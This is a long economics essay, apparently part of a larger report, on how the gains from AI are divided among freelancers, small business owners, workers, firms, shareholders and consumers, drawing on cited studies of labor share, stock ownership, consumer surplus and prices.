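Hasan's interviews show how the price of a job can fall. One freelancer said his community had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people were now charging $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, and then AI and template platforms such as Canva. Another freelancer said that when she asked clients why they offered less, they told her they could use AI to do the work themselves. That threat was enough to lower the offer, whether or not the client had tried using AI.

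Hasan interviewed 30 people, of whom 21 used AI for their work. Sixteen said AI was replacing freelance work, and 13 of those 16 used it themselves. Only three described pressure on prices directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Most of the 30 were students whom Hasan found through personal contacts and Facebook groups. The interviews make the mechanism believable but can't show how common it is.

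Figures from Upwork suggest that clients pay more for AI-related projects mainly because the projects are bigger. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that such projects had larger budgets and more hours. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher than for other projects for the same kind of work in the same month, while advertised hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher. Hourly contracts involved about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days.

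These comparisons are between projects, so they don't show what happens to a translator who starts using AI for her usual jobs. Advertised budgets and rates may also differ from what freelancers receive. But if AI skills were scarce enough to give freelancers much bargaining power, hourly rates for AI-related work should be more than 1.5 percent higher.

Competition for AI work also seems to be increasing. Huxiu reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production grew 90 percent over the year to early 2026, while the average contract paid 13 percent less. That would mean total spending on these contracts grew by about 65 percent, so freelancers as a group earned more from this work. Huxiu also mentions an experienced marketing consultant who used AI to take on twice as many clients and raised her hourly rate by 20 percent.

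A proper test would track both the price of the same kind of job and the hours it takes. Without both, we cannot tell which row of the translator's table is most typical. But the evidence on contracts and earnings makes the second row, where price and workload hold steady, unlikely for most people who sell writing or translation online. Lower demand seems to be a bigger problem for them than platform fees.

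### Small business owners

Most self-employed people don't sell text or images online. A chatbot can't wash cars, for example, so it can't replace a car-wash owner's service, but it can advise her on how to run her business. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al.) tests whether such advice raises owners' income.

Researchers ran an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya from May to November 2023. Half got access through WhatsApp to an adviser built on GPT-4, and the other half got an online business training guide. On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than most before the experiment, those with the adviser did almost 10 percent worse than those with the guide. Among the stronger half, those with the adviser may have done more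 than 15 percent better. The researchers are more confident that the adviser affected the two groups differently than that it helped the stronger one.

The weaker owners more often followed generic advice to cut prices or spend more on advertising, even though their questions and the answers they got were no worse, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Such advice can be costly for a business with thin margins. If a car wash charges $5 and spends $4 on each car, cutting the price by 10 percent halves its profit per car, so it needs twice as many customers to earn the same profit. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One car-wash owner began selling cold sodas to waiting customers, and an internet cafe owner rented out gaming accessories.

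The Kenyan owners had direct access to AI and would have kept any gains, but many gained nothing. A current model might give better advice than GPT-4 did in 2023, especially if it had access to the business's accounts. Newer trials may show whether training helps. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025) is a registered trial, by researchers in Chile and Belgium, of a short online course on generative AI and basic business practices. *AI Adoption* (Aristidou et al., 2025) is testing ways to increase the use of AI in small and medium-sized British firms.

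*Mapping AI into Production*, a later experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, found much larger gains. The researchers showed some of the startups how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. Compared with the control group, these startups found 44 percent more uses for AI, were 18 percent more likely to acquire paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, both groups had received AI credits, access to frontier models and technical training, so the experiment measured the value of knowing what to do with AI rather than the value of having it.

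The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups. If ten firms each have $100,000 in revenue and one grows to $1 million, average revenue rises 1.9-fold, but the owners of the other nine gain nothing. Revenue also differs from founders' income, and founders of fast-growing startups are hardly typical of the self-employed. The startups with the extra information wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment than the control group, but they did not want more workers.

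## How much of the gain goes to firms and their owners?

Pay records show that little of AI's gain has reached workers' wages so far, but they can't show who got the rest. If firms and their owners are keeping most of it, the labor share should be falling. In the United States, it has fallen to its lowest level since official records began in 1947.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the labor share of nonfarm businesses at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which it lists as the record low. Reports from earlier in the year have different numbers because the bureau revises its figures as better data arrive. Indeed Hiring Lab reported 54.1 percent for the first quarter, which the bureau later lowered to 53.7. The bureau first published 52.8 percent for the second quarter, but it has since revised its data back to 2021, and that figure must now be at least 53.0 for the record low to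 hold. The next revision is due on December 8, 2026.

These revisions are small compared with the long decline in the labor share. According to S&P Global (2026), the share averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s, 61.7 percent in the 1990s and 55.5 percent since the start of 2020. Real hourly compensation still grew 1.0 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, about half as fast as productivity.

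Workers' measured share of income differs between data series. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses Commerce Department figures for the whole economy, including government. On that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half of US income.

### Who gets the other half?

It is tempting to assume that owners get everything workers don't. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, show why this is wrong. They work at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on business. They divided each dollar of US income in the second quarter of 2026 as follows:

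| Where the dollar went | Cents |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 41.5 |
| Benefits | 8.9 |
| After-tax profits, interest and rents | almost 17 |
| Income of self-employed people and partners | 6.7 |
| Depreciation | almost 17 |
| Taxes on production and imports | 7.0 |
| Corporate income taxes | 2.8 |

Depreciation is the cost of replacing buildings, equipment and software as they wear out, so it makes nobody richer. This matters for AI because servers wear out or become outdated within a few years. If a $100,000 server lasts five years, the company that buys it has to earn $20,000 a year just to replace it. A boom in data centers can therefore lower the labor share even if their owners make no profit.

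Excluding depreciation and taxes, workers got 68.3 percent of income in the second quarter, owners 22.6 percent, and self-employed people and partners 9.1 percent. Workers' share on this measure was about 69 percent in the late 1940s, close to today's level, and 75 percent in the 1970s. But DiSalvo and York subtract corporate income tax from profits and don't subtract income tax from wages. Adding the corporate tax back would raise owners' share to about 25 percent. Even on their figures, owners' share has grown from 17 percent in 2000, with the largest jump in 2020 and 2021.

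### Owners who also work

Income from self-employment is partly pay for work and partly a return on investment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people pay themselves the average hourly compensation of employees, and counts the rest of their income as capital income. DiSalvo and York estimate that the share of self-employment income counted as capital income rose from less than a fifth in 1990 to about half today. By their figures, this could account for 2 to 3 percentage points of the decline in the official labor share.

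The method could also misclassify self-employed workers' gains from AI as gains for capital. Suppose employees average $30 an hour and AI raises a self-employed bookkeeper's income from $30 to $40 an hour. The bureau's method would count the additional $10 as capital income, even if her only capital is a laptop.

Tax rules create a similar problem among incorporated firms. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) studies pass-throughs, which are businesses whose profits go straight onto their owners' personal tax returns. An owner who works in such a business can often save tax by taking less salary and more profit. If a consultant cuts her salary from $300,000 to $150,000 and takes the other $150,000 as profit, she does the same work for the same total income, but labor's measured share falls. The law requires a "reasonable wage",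 but the newsletter Platypus Economics points out that this leaves owners a lot of discretion.

Many firms with high labor costs also stopped being ordinary corporations, which lowered the labor share of the corporations that remained. Economists including Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick estimate that relabeling and reorganization explain about a third of the decline in the corporate labor share from 1978 to 2017. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research center at the University of Chicago, reports that the share fell from 62.9 to 57.9 percent, so by this estimate the two changes account for about 1.6 of the 5 percentage points.

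When employees get part of their pay in shares, it is harder to separate workers' gains from owners' gains. Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026) describes Zwick and Zidar's argument that when such shares rise in value, tax rules tend to count some of the increase as capital income. Engineers at successful AI companies may be getting much of their gain through such shares.

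These corrections raise labor's measured share without making ordinary workers better off. According to the economist Jared Bernstein's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Zidar and Zwick find most of the missing labor income in professional services, finance and health care. Counting a law partner's profits as pay raises average pay but doesn't change what a clerk at the firm earns.

### Do retained profits benefit shareholders?

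The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, raises a different objection. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026) compares how much different kinds of income grew from the first quarter of 2015 to the first quarter of 2026, without adjusting for inflation.

| Type of income | Growth |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 68% |
| Rental income, including the value of living in one's own home | 92% |
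| Taxes on production and imports | 87% |
| Corporate profits after tax | 113% |
| Profits not paid out as dividends | 168% |
| Dividends and interest | 52% |

Long concludes that companies reinvested most of the growth in profits rather than paying it to shareholders, whose dividends and interest grew more slowly than wages. But profits that a company keeps still belong to its shareholders, and their shares become more valuable if the company invests the money well. Companies also use profits to buy back their own shares, which pays shareholders cash that isn't counted as a dividend. So these figures don't show that shareholders gained less than workers.

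Long makes a stronger case that reinvested profits could help workers later. If investment makes computing power abundant, wages could catch up with output, as they did after Engels' pause, but workers would have to wait.

Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that the rate of return on capital in nonfinancial corporations was above historical norms through early 2026. Some of the shift from workers to owners is therefore real, although measurement problems exaggerate it. But according to Feroli, returns moved to a higher level around the time of the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed.

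### Did AI cause the fall?

Most of the decline in the labor share came too early for frontier AI to have caused it. The official share is now almost 9 points below its 1990s average. According to the New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), the share was only 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level in June 2026.

The New York Fed's economists also compared the latest decline in the labor share with earlier ones. Before 2000, the share typically rose during a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again later in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008, it fell more steeply and didn't recover much. Its path since the pandemic looks more like the older pattern, although it hasn't yet risen again. The economists conclude that the recent decline is not new.

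They also found that shifts toward industries that pay out less of their income in wages explained little or none of the decline between 2019 and 2024, across 14 major sectors. Payroll's share fell within industries, as it had after the previous two recessions. This doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because AI could also lower labor's share within an industry. The comparison also ends before most of the growth in AI use.

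Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, also thinks the productivity gains behind the decline in the labor share largely predate AI. *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026), a *Fortune* article based partly on an interview with Daco, attributes those gains to a decade of ordinary automation, slower hiring after the pandemic and capital spending. Inflation also lowers the labor share when firms raise prices faster than pay. Daco expects AI to reduce the share further if a limited number of firms keep capturing the gains.

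Indeed Hiring Lab's figures fit this view. Growth in total factor productivity slowed from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025. Capital spending, some of it on AI, contributed more to output per hour. If AI were already making most firms much more efficient, growth in total factor productivity should have sped up, unless something else was holding it back.

A rough calculation gives an idea of AI's possible contribution. Suppose AI has raised output by 2 percent, about as much as workers' reported time savings would suggest, and that the labor share would otherwise be 55 percent. If workers got 29 cents of each added dollar, as in Johnston and Makridis's study, the share would fall to 54.5 percent:

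> (55 + 0.29 × 2) / 102 = 54.5%

If workers got none of the added output, labor's share would fall to 53.9 percent. So AI could plausibly account for about half a percentage point of the decline, and about 1 point in the extreme case. It could account for more if it also weakened workers' bargaining power enough to slow raises for work that AI hasn't changed.

Evidence from Europe also points to a small effect, at least for older kinds of AI. *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025) uses data for 2000 to 2017. It estimates that a region's labor share falls by 0.5 to 1.6 percent, which is less than one percentage point, when AI innovation there doubles. Highly skilled and medium-skilled workers lost most, mainly through lower wages. But the study measures where people develop AI, not where they use it, and language models were not yet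 in general use. The result is a reason to expect AI to favor capital, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is today.

### Large firms and small firms

The gains that firms keep are also spread unevenly among them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives, mostly in late 2025, about AI's effects on their companies. On average, the executives credited AI with raising labor productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025 and expected a 3.0 percent increase in 2026.

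Baslandze and colleagues got smaller estimates when they calculated the gains from the changes in revenue and employment that the same executives attributed to AI. These estimates for 2025 were about 0.8 percent in finance and other highly skilled services and 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. They think some improvements have yet to show up in revenue. Executives, like workers, may also overestimate what AI does for them.

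Even the smaller figures may overstate the gain to the economy, because a firm's revenue can rise without total output rising. If a bank uses AI to win $1 million of business from another bank, its revenue per employee rises while the other bank's falls. A firm that raises its prices also looks more productive on this measure. The gains executives reported were most closely linked to new products and better ways of reaching customers, so some firms may be gaining at their competitors' expense.

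Executives at large companies expected AI to reduce their workforce, while those at small companies expected modest growth. Their forecasts, weighted to represent the whole economy, put the reduction in employment from AI at less than 0.4 percent in 2026. They also expected routine clerical jobs' share of employment to fall by more than 2 percentage points over three years, mostly at large firms. Clerks at large companies may have better AI tools but less secure jobs.

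*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used employees' résumés to identify firms that hired AI specialists during the 2010s. These firms grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mostly by developing new products. The growth occurred mainly among firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

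A small firm can now buy a chatbot subscription instead of hiring a team of specialists, which may weaken this pattern. In the executives' survey, large companies were more likely to have invested in AI by the end of 2025. But among companies that did invest, small ones spent somewhat more per employee, mainly on expenses such as software subscriptions.

### How superstar firms lower the labor share

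The labor share can fall even if no firm pays a smaller part of its income in wages. Suppose a traditional retailer pays 70 percent of its income to workers and a more automated competitor pays 40 percent. If each produces half of the industry's income, the industry's labor share is 55 percent. If the automated firm grows to 60 percent of the industry's income and both firms keep paying workers the same percentages, the labor share drops to 52 percent.

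*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that much of the decline in the labor share before AI came from sales shifting toward very productive firms with low labor shares. The labor share fell most in industries where sales became most concentrated. This is consistent with the New York Fed's finding, because a shift in sales from one retailer to another happens within one industry. Smith and colleagues' correction for relabeled income removes part of the decline among medium-sized service firms, so superstar firms account for a larger part of the remaining decline.

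Frontier AI could strengthen the pattern if large firms gain more from it than small firms do. It could also help small firms compete by giving them cheap access to programming, legal advice and marketing. Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) treats both outcomes as possible in the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*. Barr's main concern is concentration among AI developers, which benefit from scale in data and computing power and can use their own models to build better ones.

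Barr said in November that competition between developers has so far kept access to AI fairly broad (*US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap*, IANS, 2026). The rapid fall in the price of a given level of capability supports his claim, because a developer with a secure monopoly would have less reason to cut prices.

### Following the money to the chipmaker

When an employer pays for AI, the money passes through several companies. Suppose the clerk's employer pays a software vendor $6 a week for her AI tool. The vendor pays $4 of that to the model's developer, the developer pays a cloud company $3 for computing power, and the cloud company pays a chipmaker $2 for chips. Together the four companies report revenue of $15 ($6 + $4 + $3 + $2), but the employer has paid only $6. Adding up the revenue of AI companies therefore counts some of the money more than once.

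Each company also keeps less than its revenue. In this example, the developer takes in $4 but has only $1 left for salaries, research and profit after paying for computing power.

Anthropic's accounts show how far revenue can differ from profit. According to *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), the company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Yet it made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. It has also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, so much of its future revenue will go to other companies too.

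Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. Such a charge usually arises when a company becomes more valuable, because the right to convert is then worth more. So an AI developer can report a large loss in a quarter when its investors are getting richer. An operating loss doesn't mean the company is worth less either, because some of its spending goes into training models it expects to sell later.

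Chipmakers have kept much more of their revenue as profit. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reported $72.9 billion in profit on $130.5 billion in revenue, or about 56 cents per dollar. Much of that profit probably comes from scarcity, since few other companies could supply comparable chips. If competitors catch up or demand slows, chip prices should fall, and some of that profit would go to cloud companies, developers or their customers.

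Some of the money leaves the United States. Roytburg cites calculations by the economist Joseph Politano that net imports of large computers, the customs category for AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023. Buying an imported server adds nothing to US output that year, because the import is subtracted from the investment. American workers may still gain from building and running the data center. Roytburg mentions a manager in Chicago who told the Federal Reserve that construction and manufacturing there would be in recession without data centers.

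The companies that sell AI probably receive only a minority of the value it creates for users. US employers were paying workers at a rate of about $16 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026. Workers reported that AI saved 2.2 percent of all work hours, which would be worth about $360 billion a year at average pay. Anthropic's worldwide revenue is running at about $68 billion a year. Employers and workers who use AI therefore seem to keep a lot of the gain, but we can't calculate the exact division from these numbers because other developers also sell AI, many customers are outside the United States, and the time savings are workers' own estimates.

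The executives' survey gives a similar impression. Median revenue was $46 million, and median expected spending on AI in 2026 was $35,000. At a firm with that revenue, a 0.4 percent productivity gain would add $184,000 in revenue with the same staff, more than five times the AI spending. Some of the added revenue would go toward materials and other costs, and the two medians may not describe the same firm. Still, for an ordinary company, how the employer divides the gain probably matters more to its workers than what the AI vendor charges.

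### Who owns the shares?

Workers can also be owners. Beren (2026) reports in *58% of Americans Own Stocks* that 58 percent of American families owned shares in 2022, including through retirement accounts and mutual funds, up from 53 percent in 2019. Only 21 percent directly owned shares in individual companies. The median holding in the bottom half was $12,600, presumably counting only families that owned shares.

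Suppose the clerk has $12,600 in shares and AI raises their value by 10 percent, a one-time gain of $1,260. The time AI saves her is worth $36 a week, or $1,872 a year. If her pay rose by that full amount, she would gain more in a single year than from the rise in her shares. If AI instead left her pay 2 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, she would lose about $1,250 a year, wiping out the gain on her shares within about a year.

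A small part of the population owns most shares. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) cites Federal Reserve figures for the third quarter of 2025. The table shows how a $1 trillion rise in share values would be divided if each group gained in proportion to the shares it already owned, assuming 130 million households.

| Households by wealth | Share of stocks and mutual funds | Average gain per household |
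|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 50.2% | $386,000 |
| Next 9% | 37.2% | $31,800 |
| Next 40% | 11.5% | $2,200 |
| Bottom half | 1.1% | $170 |

These figures make ownership look somewhat more concentrated than it is, because the Federal Reserve counts shares in workplace pension plans separately. If the clerk has her own retirement account, such as a 401(k), she benefits when the shares in it rise. If her employer has promised her a fixed pension instead, higher share prices make it easier for the employer to pay but don't increase what she gets.

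A stock boom therefore tends to widen wealth gaps. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. According to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026), the richest 1 percent held 31.7 percent of all wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since the Second World War, mainly because of three years of stock gains. AI is only one of the reasons share prices rose, and part of the increase reflects profits that investors expect from AI but that don't exist yet.

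### What happens when shareholders spend their gains?

People who own no shares can still benefit if shareholders spend their gains on things that workers produce. Bayraktar estimates that each additional dollar of share value from AI leads to about 1.6 cents of consumer spending.

The calculation divides households into two groups. The wealthiest tenth own 87.4 percent of shares, and Bayraktar assumes that they spend 0.8 cents of each additional dollar of wealth. Everyone else owns 12.6 percent and spends 7.5 cents:

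> 0.874 × 0.8 cents + 0.126 × 7.5 cents = 1.6 cents

More than half of the spending comes from the 90 percent of households that get only an eighth of the gains. If a dollar of gains were divided among the groups in proportion to their numbers, spending would rise by about 6.8 cents. So the effect is small mainly because the people who own most of the shares spend so little of any increase in the shares' value.

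Workers would get only part of the 1.6 cents. If a $1 trillion rise in share values leads to $16 billion in spending and workers receive about half of that as pay, they get about $8 billion, or about 0.8 cents for each dollar of shareholders' gains. Some of that pay would go to workers abroad, because people also buy imported goods. The calculation leaves out the further spending by workers who receive this pay.

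The estimate is rough because the ownership figures divide households by wealth, while the Federal Reserve's spending rates divide them by income, with one rate for the top fifth and another for everyone else. A retired couple with $3 million in shares and a modest income is in the top group by wealth but may not be by income. If the wealthiest tenth spent 3 cents of each additional dollar, the total would be 3.6 cents. Spending rates of this kind usually describe a single year, so the total could also grow if share prices stayed high. But even several times 1.6 cents would leave most of the gain with shareholders for years.

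Bayraktar also weighs this spending against workers' losses and concludes that AI in the US falls just short of raising consumption broadly. This conclusion deserves little weight. It assumes that for each dollar of AI profits, exposed workers lose 2.5 cents in pay and workers in general gain 0.5 cents. Bayraktar describes these numbers as inputs for testing the model, not measurements, and small changes to them reverse the result.

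Shareholders' gains can also reach other people in ways besides spending. Governments tax some of the gains when shareholders sell, and can own shares on the public's behalf. High share prices also make it easier for companies to raise money for new investment. But relying on shareholders' spending is risky for workers who own no shares. CBS News cites an estimate by the economist Mark Zandi that the top tenth of earners accounted for nearly half of US consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025. If AI shares fell sharply and these households cut back, people who work in shops, restaurants and hotels could lose hours or jobs, even if they had gained little from the boom.

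## Do the gains reach people as lower prices and free services?

A worker whose pay never changes still gains if AI makes the things she buys cheaper, even if she owns no shares and doesn't use AI herself. But this depends on sellers cutting the prices of those things.

### How a saving reaches customers

Suppose an accounting firm spends $100 on each tax return it prepares, mostly on staff time, and AI cuts this to $84, including what the firm pays for the AI. If only this firm has the tool, it can go on charging about what its rivals charge and keep the $16. Once its rivals have the tool too, any of them can charge $90 and win customers at a profit. They keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $84, and customers get nearly all of the saving.

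A firm without rivals would also cut its price, but by less. Say nobody would pay $200 for a return, and each dollar off that price brings in one more customer. The firm's most profitable price is then halfway between its cost and $200:

> price = (200 + cost) / 2

When the firm's cost per customer falls from $100 to $84, it cuts its price from $150 to $142, so customers get $8 of the $16 saving. The firm's profit rises from $2,500 to $3,364 because it now has 58 customers instead of 50 and earns $58 on each instead of $50. The split would change if demand responded differently to price.

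AI can also help a dominant firm charge more. Veldkamp points out in *AI and the Future of Labor Markets* that monopolists can use data to raise prices, which erodes real wages. In a competitive market, rivals would undercut a firm that tried this.

Even with full competition, the gain so far would be modest. If AI saves 2.2 percent of work hours and pay makes up about 55 percent of business revenue, costs fall by about 1.2 percent of revenue. Someone who spends $1,000 a week would gain about $12 a week if firms passed on all of it. Overall prices probably wouldn't fall, because central banks aim for some inflation, but they would rise a little more slowly relative to pay. Spread over several years, that difference is hard to notice because inflation can change by more than that in one year.

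AI has also pushed some prices up. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that prices have risen for data-center components such as memory chips. Phones and laptops also need memory chips, so households may be paying for a small part of the data-center boom. The economists also think AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far, which leaves firms little to pass on to customers. AI itself has become much cheaper, and some freelance work probably has too, but neither takes up much of a typical worker's budget.

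To measure AI's effect on prices directly, researchers would have to track the price of the same product at firms that adopt AI and at similar firms that don't. Revenue figures can miss gains that firms pass on to customers. If a firm does 5 percent more work with the same staff and cuts its prices by 5 percent, its revenue per employee barely changes, even though its customers benefit. This may be one reason why the executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported bigger productivity gains than their firms' revenue implied. The case that customers will get most of the gain from AI therefore rests mainly on what happened with earlier technologies.

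### What innovators kept in the past

The best-known estimate, from the economist William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), is that innovators kept about 2 percent of the value their innovations created in US nonfarm businesses between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers.

Nordhaus reasoned that if innovators kept much of the gain, prices would fall more slowly than costs, and profits would rise whenever productivity grew quickly. He found little sign of either in the national data. From those data he estimated that innovators kept about 7 percent of the gain at first, and he judged that imitation and competition then reduced that share by about 20 percent a year.

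An innovator who keeps 7 percent of the savings in the first year can end up with only about 2 percent of their total value. If an innovation saves $100 a year forever, the innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, $4.48 in the third, and a fifth less each year after that. At a discount rate of 9 percent a year, the innovator's income is worth about $26 today and the total saving about $1,211, so the innovator's share is 2.2 percent.

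AI developers could keep more than Nordhaus's 2 percent, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Veldkamp also describes a feedback loop in which firms with more data grow and then collect more data. Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century of very different innovations, and some innovators kept far more. So far, though, competition has limited what AI developers can charge.

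A more important limit for workers is that the figure only covers years up to 2001, before most of the fall in the US labor share. "Consumers" here also means everyone who buys things, so people who spend more get more of the benefit.

### What would people accept to go without AI?

Many people use chatbots for free, so the price doesn't measure what a chatbot is worth to them. Economists call the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it *consumer surplus*. They can estimate it by asking people how much money they would accept to give the product up.

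Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, did this with 1,908 American AI users in March 2026. They offered each person one randomly chosen amount, from $1 to $500, to go without all AI tools for a month. From the share who said yes to each amount, they estimated how many users would accept any amount in between. Half would accept about $11. The average was far higher, at $124.50, because a minority said they would need hundreds of dollars. Multiplying the average by the number of users gives the total:

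> $124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year

In slides on an earlier version of the estimate, Collis puts the total for 2024 at $97 billion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts it at $183 billion as of July 2026, up 58 percent in a year. The growth since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

These totals are less certain than they look. About 12 percent of people turned down even $500. The method counts each of them at $500, which contributes $60 to the average, or almost half of it. Only about 270 people would have received the $500 offer, so that share depends on the answers of some 33 people. The $500 figure may be too low for these users, who might have held out for $1,000, but it may also be too high because the offers were hypothetical. Nobody had to go without anything, and those who refused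 gave up no real money.

People recruited through an online survey panel are probably keener on AI than most, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. The survey question also asks people about giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. A clerk who uses a chatbot to keep up with her colleagues might demand $200 to be the only one without it, but much less if they all had to stop. The $200 would then overstate what she gains from AI's existence.

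The median is a better guide than the average to what a typical user gets. It is about $138 a year, or 0.2 percent of the pay of a clerk who earns $1,200 a week, while the average of $124.50 a month would be 2.4 percent. The median is rising, from about $3 a month in July 2025, although the paper gives that earlier figure as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another.

Among people who already use AI, those with higher incomes value it only slightly more, and a college degree makes no clear difference. So the free tools may offer their users fairly equal benefits. But low-income adults are much less likely to use AI, and the survey covers only users.

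Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion surplus with AI companies' worldwide revenue from consumers, which they put at $14.2 billion for 2025, and conclude that consumers get most of the benefit. They also cite Nordhaus's estimate of the share of innovation's value that innovators keep, which they give as around 3 percent. Consumers probably do get more than the companies, but the comparison leaves out what businesses pay for AI, even though almost half of the people surveyed used it for work and may have counted that use in their answers. Some developers are also losing money, so investors may be paying for part of the surplus. The surplus could shrink if the free versions get worse or fill up with advertising.

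### AI at home

Much of the use behind these numbers is unrelated to work. Google's *Understanding the AI economy* reports that more than 86 percent of 15 million interactions with the company's AI tools took place outside work. Google matched these interactions with the activities in the American Time Use Survey, an official record of how people spend their days.

Coyle, an economist who advised Google on the project, reports in *Unpaid Work in the AI Age* (2026) that education's share of AI conversations was 5.8 times its share of people's time. For government services and civic obligations, such as taxes and licenses, the figure was nearly 20. This suggests that people turn to AI for chores they find difficult, though paperwork may still be a small part of AI use. An activity that takes up 0.1 percent of people's time would account for only 2 percent of conversations even if its share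 of them were 20 times as large. Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell add in *AI, household time, and productivity* (2026) that people use AI less for physical work such as cooking and cleaning, which still takes up a lot of their time.

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, tried to measure how much time this saves. They used records of all online activity on home computers in more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. Because people who choose to use ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, the study compared households by how much time they had spent in 2021 on websites whose job ChatGPT could later do. Households that had spent more time on those sites were more likely to start using ChatGPT.

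By this method, ChatGPT made adopters spend about four and a half times as long on leisure sites but didn't change their time on productive tasks such as studying and job hunting. Blank and colleagues used an economic model to infer that productive online tasks became 76 to 176 percent more efficient. A task that once took an hour would then take 22 to 34 minutes.

The estimate rests on a small difference in adoption. By December 2024, a household with exposure one standard deviation higher was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT. The estimate implies that these households spent about 4 percent more time on leisure sites, and Blank and colleagues attribute all of that increase to the few additional adopters. If part of the increase had another cause, that part would be magnified 40-fold in the estimate. For example, families that used education and job sites heavily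 in 2021, during the pandemic, might have returned to films and games anyway. Blank and colleagues adjust for demographics, region and the broad mix of sites, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

It's also unclear where the extra leisure came from. Productive time on the computer stayed the same, so total browsing must have gone up, but the data don't cover phones or anything offline. People might have saved time on offline chores, or watched on a laptop what they used to watch on television. The study does support the narrower findings that people mostly used ChatGPT at home around productive tasks, and that richer and younger households took it up faster, with the gap still widening.

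### Can free services pay the rent?

A worker who would need $124.50 to give up her chatbot for a month is better off for having it, but she can't pay rent with that consumer surplus. She has more cash only if the chatbot replaces something she used to buy.

The gains sometimes reach people this way. Coyle gives the example of a British lawyer who might charge £12,000 to handle a dead parent's estate. Much of the work is paperwork that a free chatbot can increasingly do. A family that would have hired the lawyer but now uses the chatbot saves most of the £12,000, though it spends its own evenings on the work and takes on some risk of mistakes. A family that could never have afforded the lawyer gets help it would otherwise have gone without, but saves no money. Families with little to inherit don't gain much in either case.

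The £12,000 was also income for the law firm, which used part of it to pay an assistant who filled in forms. If enough families stop paying, that assistant may lose hours or her job. Measured output would fall, because national statistics count the lawyer's fee but not the family's unpaid work. Coyle points out that the opposite happened in the 1970s and 1980s, when measured growth rose partly because more married women took paid jobs.

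For most workers, the bigger problem is that AI first lowers the prices of things they spend little on. It helps most with office work, so its effects should show up early in accounting, legal advice, software, translation and customer service. Poorer households spend a larger share of their money on housing and food than richer ones, and families with young children or frail parents may also spend heavily on care.

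A renter who spends $3,000 a month might pay $1,200 for rent, $500 for food and $150 for services such as banking, software and tax preparation. If AI cuts the price of those services by 10 percent, she saves $15 a month, but a 2 percent rent increase costs her $24. Cheaper office work also lowers food prices a little, since supermarkets employ accountants and buyers. But if office work makes up 3 percent of her food bill, making it 10 percent cheaper saves her only $1.50 a month.

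Rent is especially hard for AI to bring down. Software can speed up building plans and permit applications, but it can't add land near jobs. Where housing is scarce and AI raises local incomes, tenants may bid up rents and lose part of their gain to landlords.

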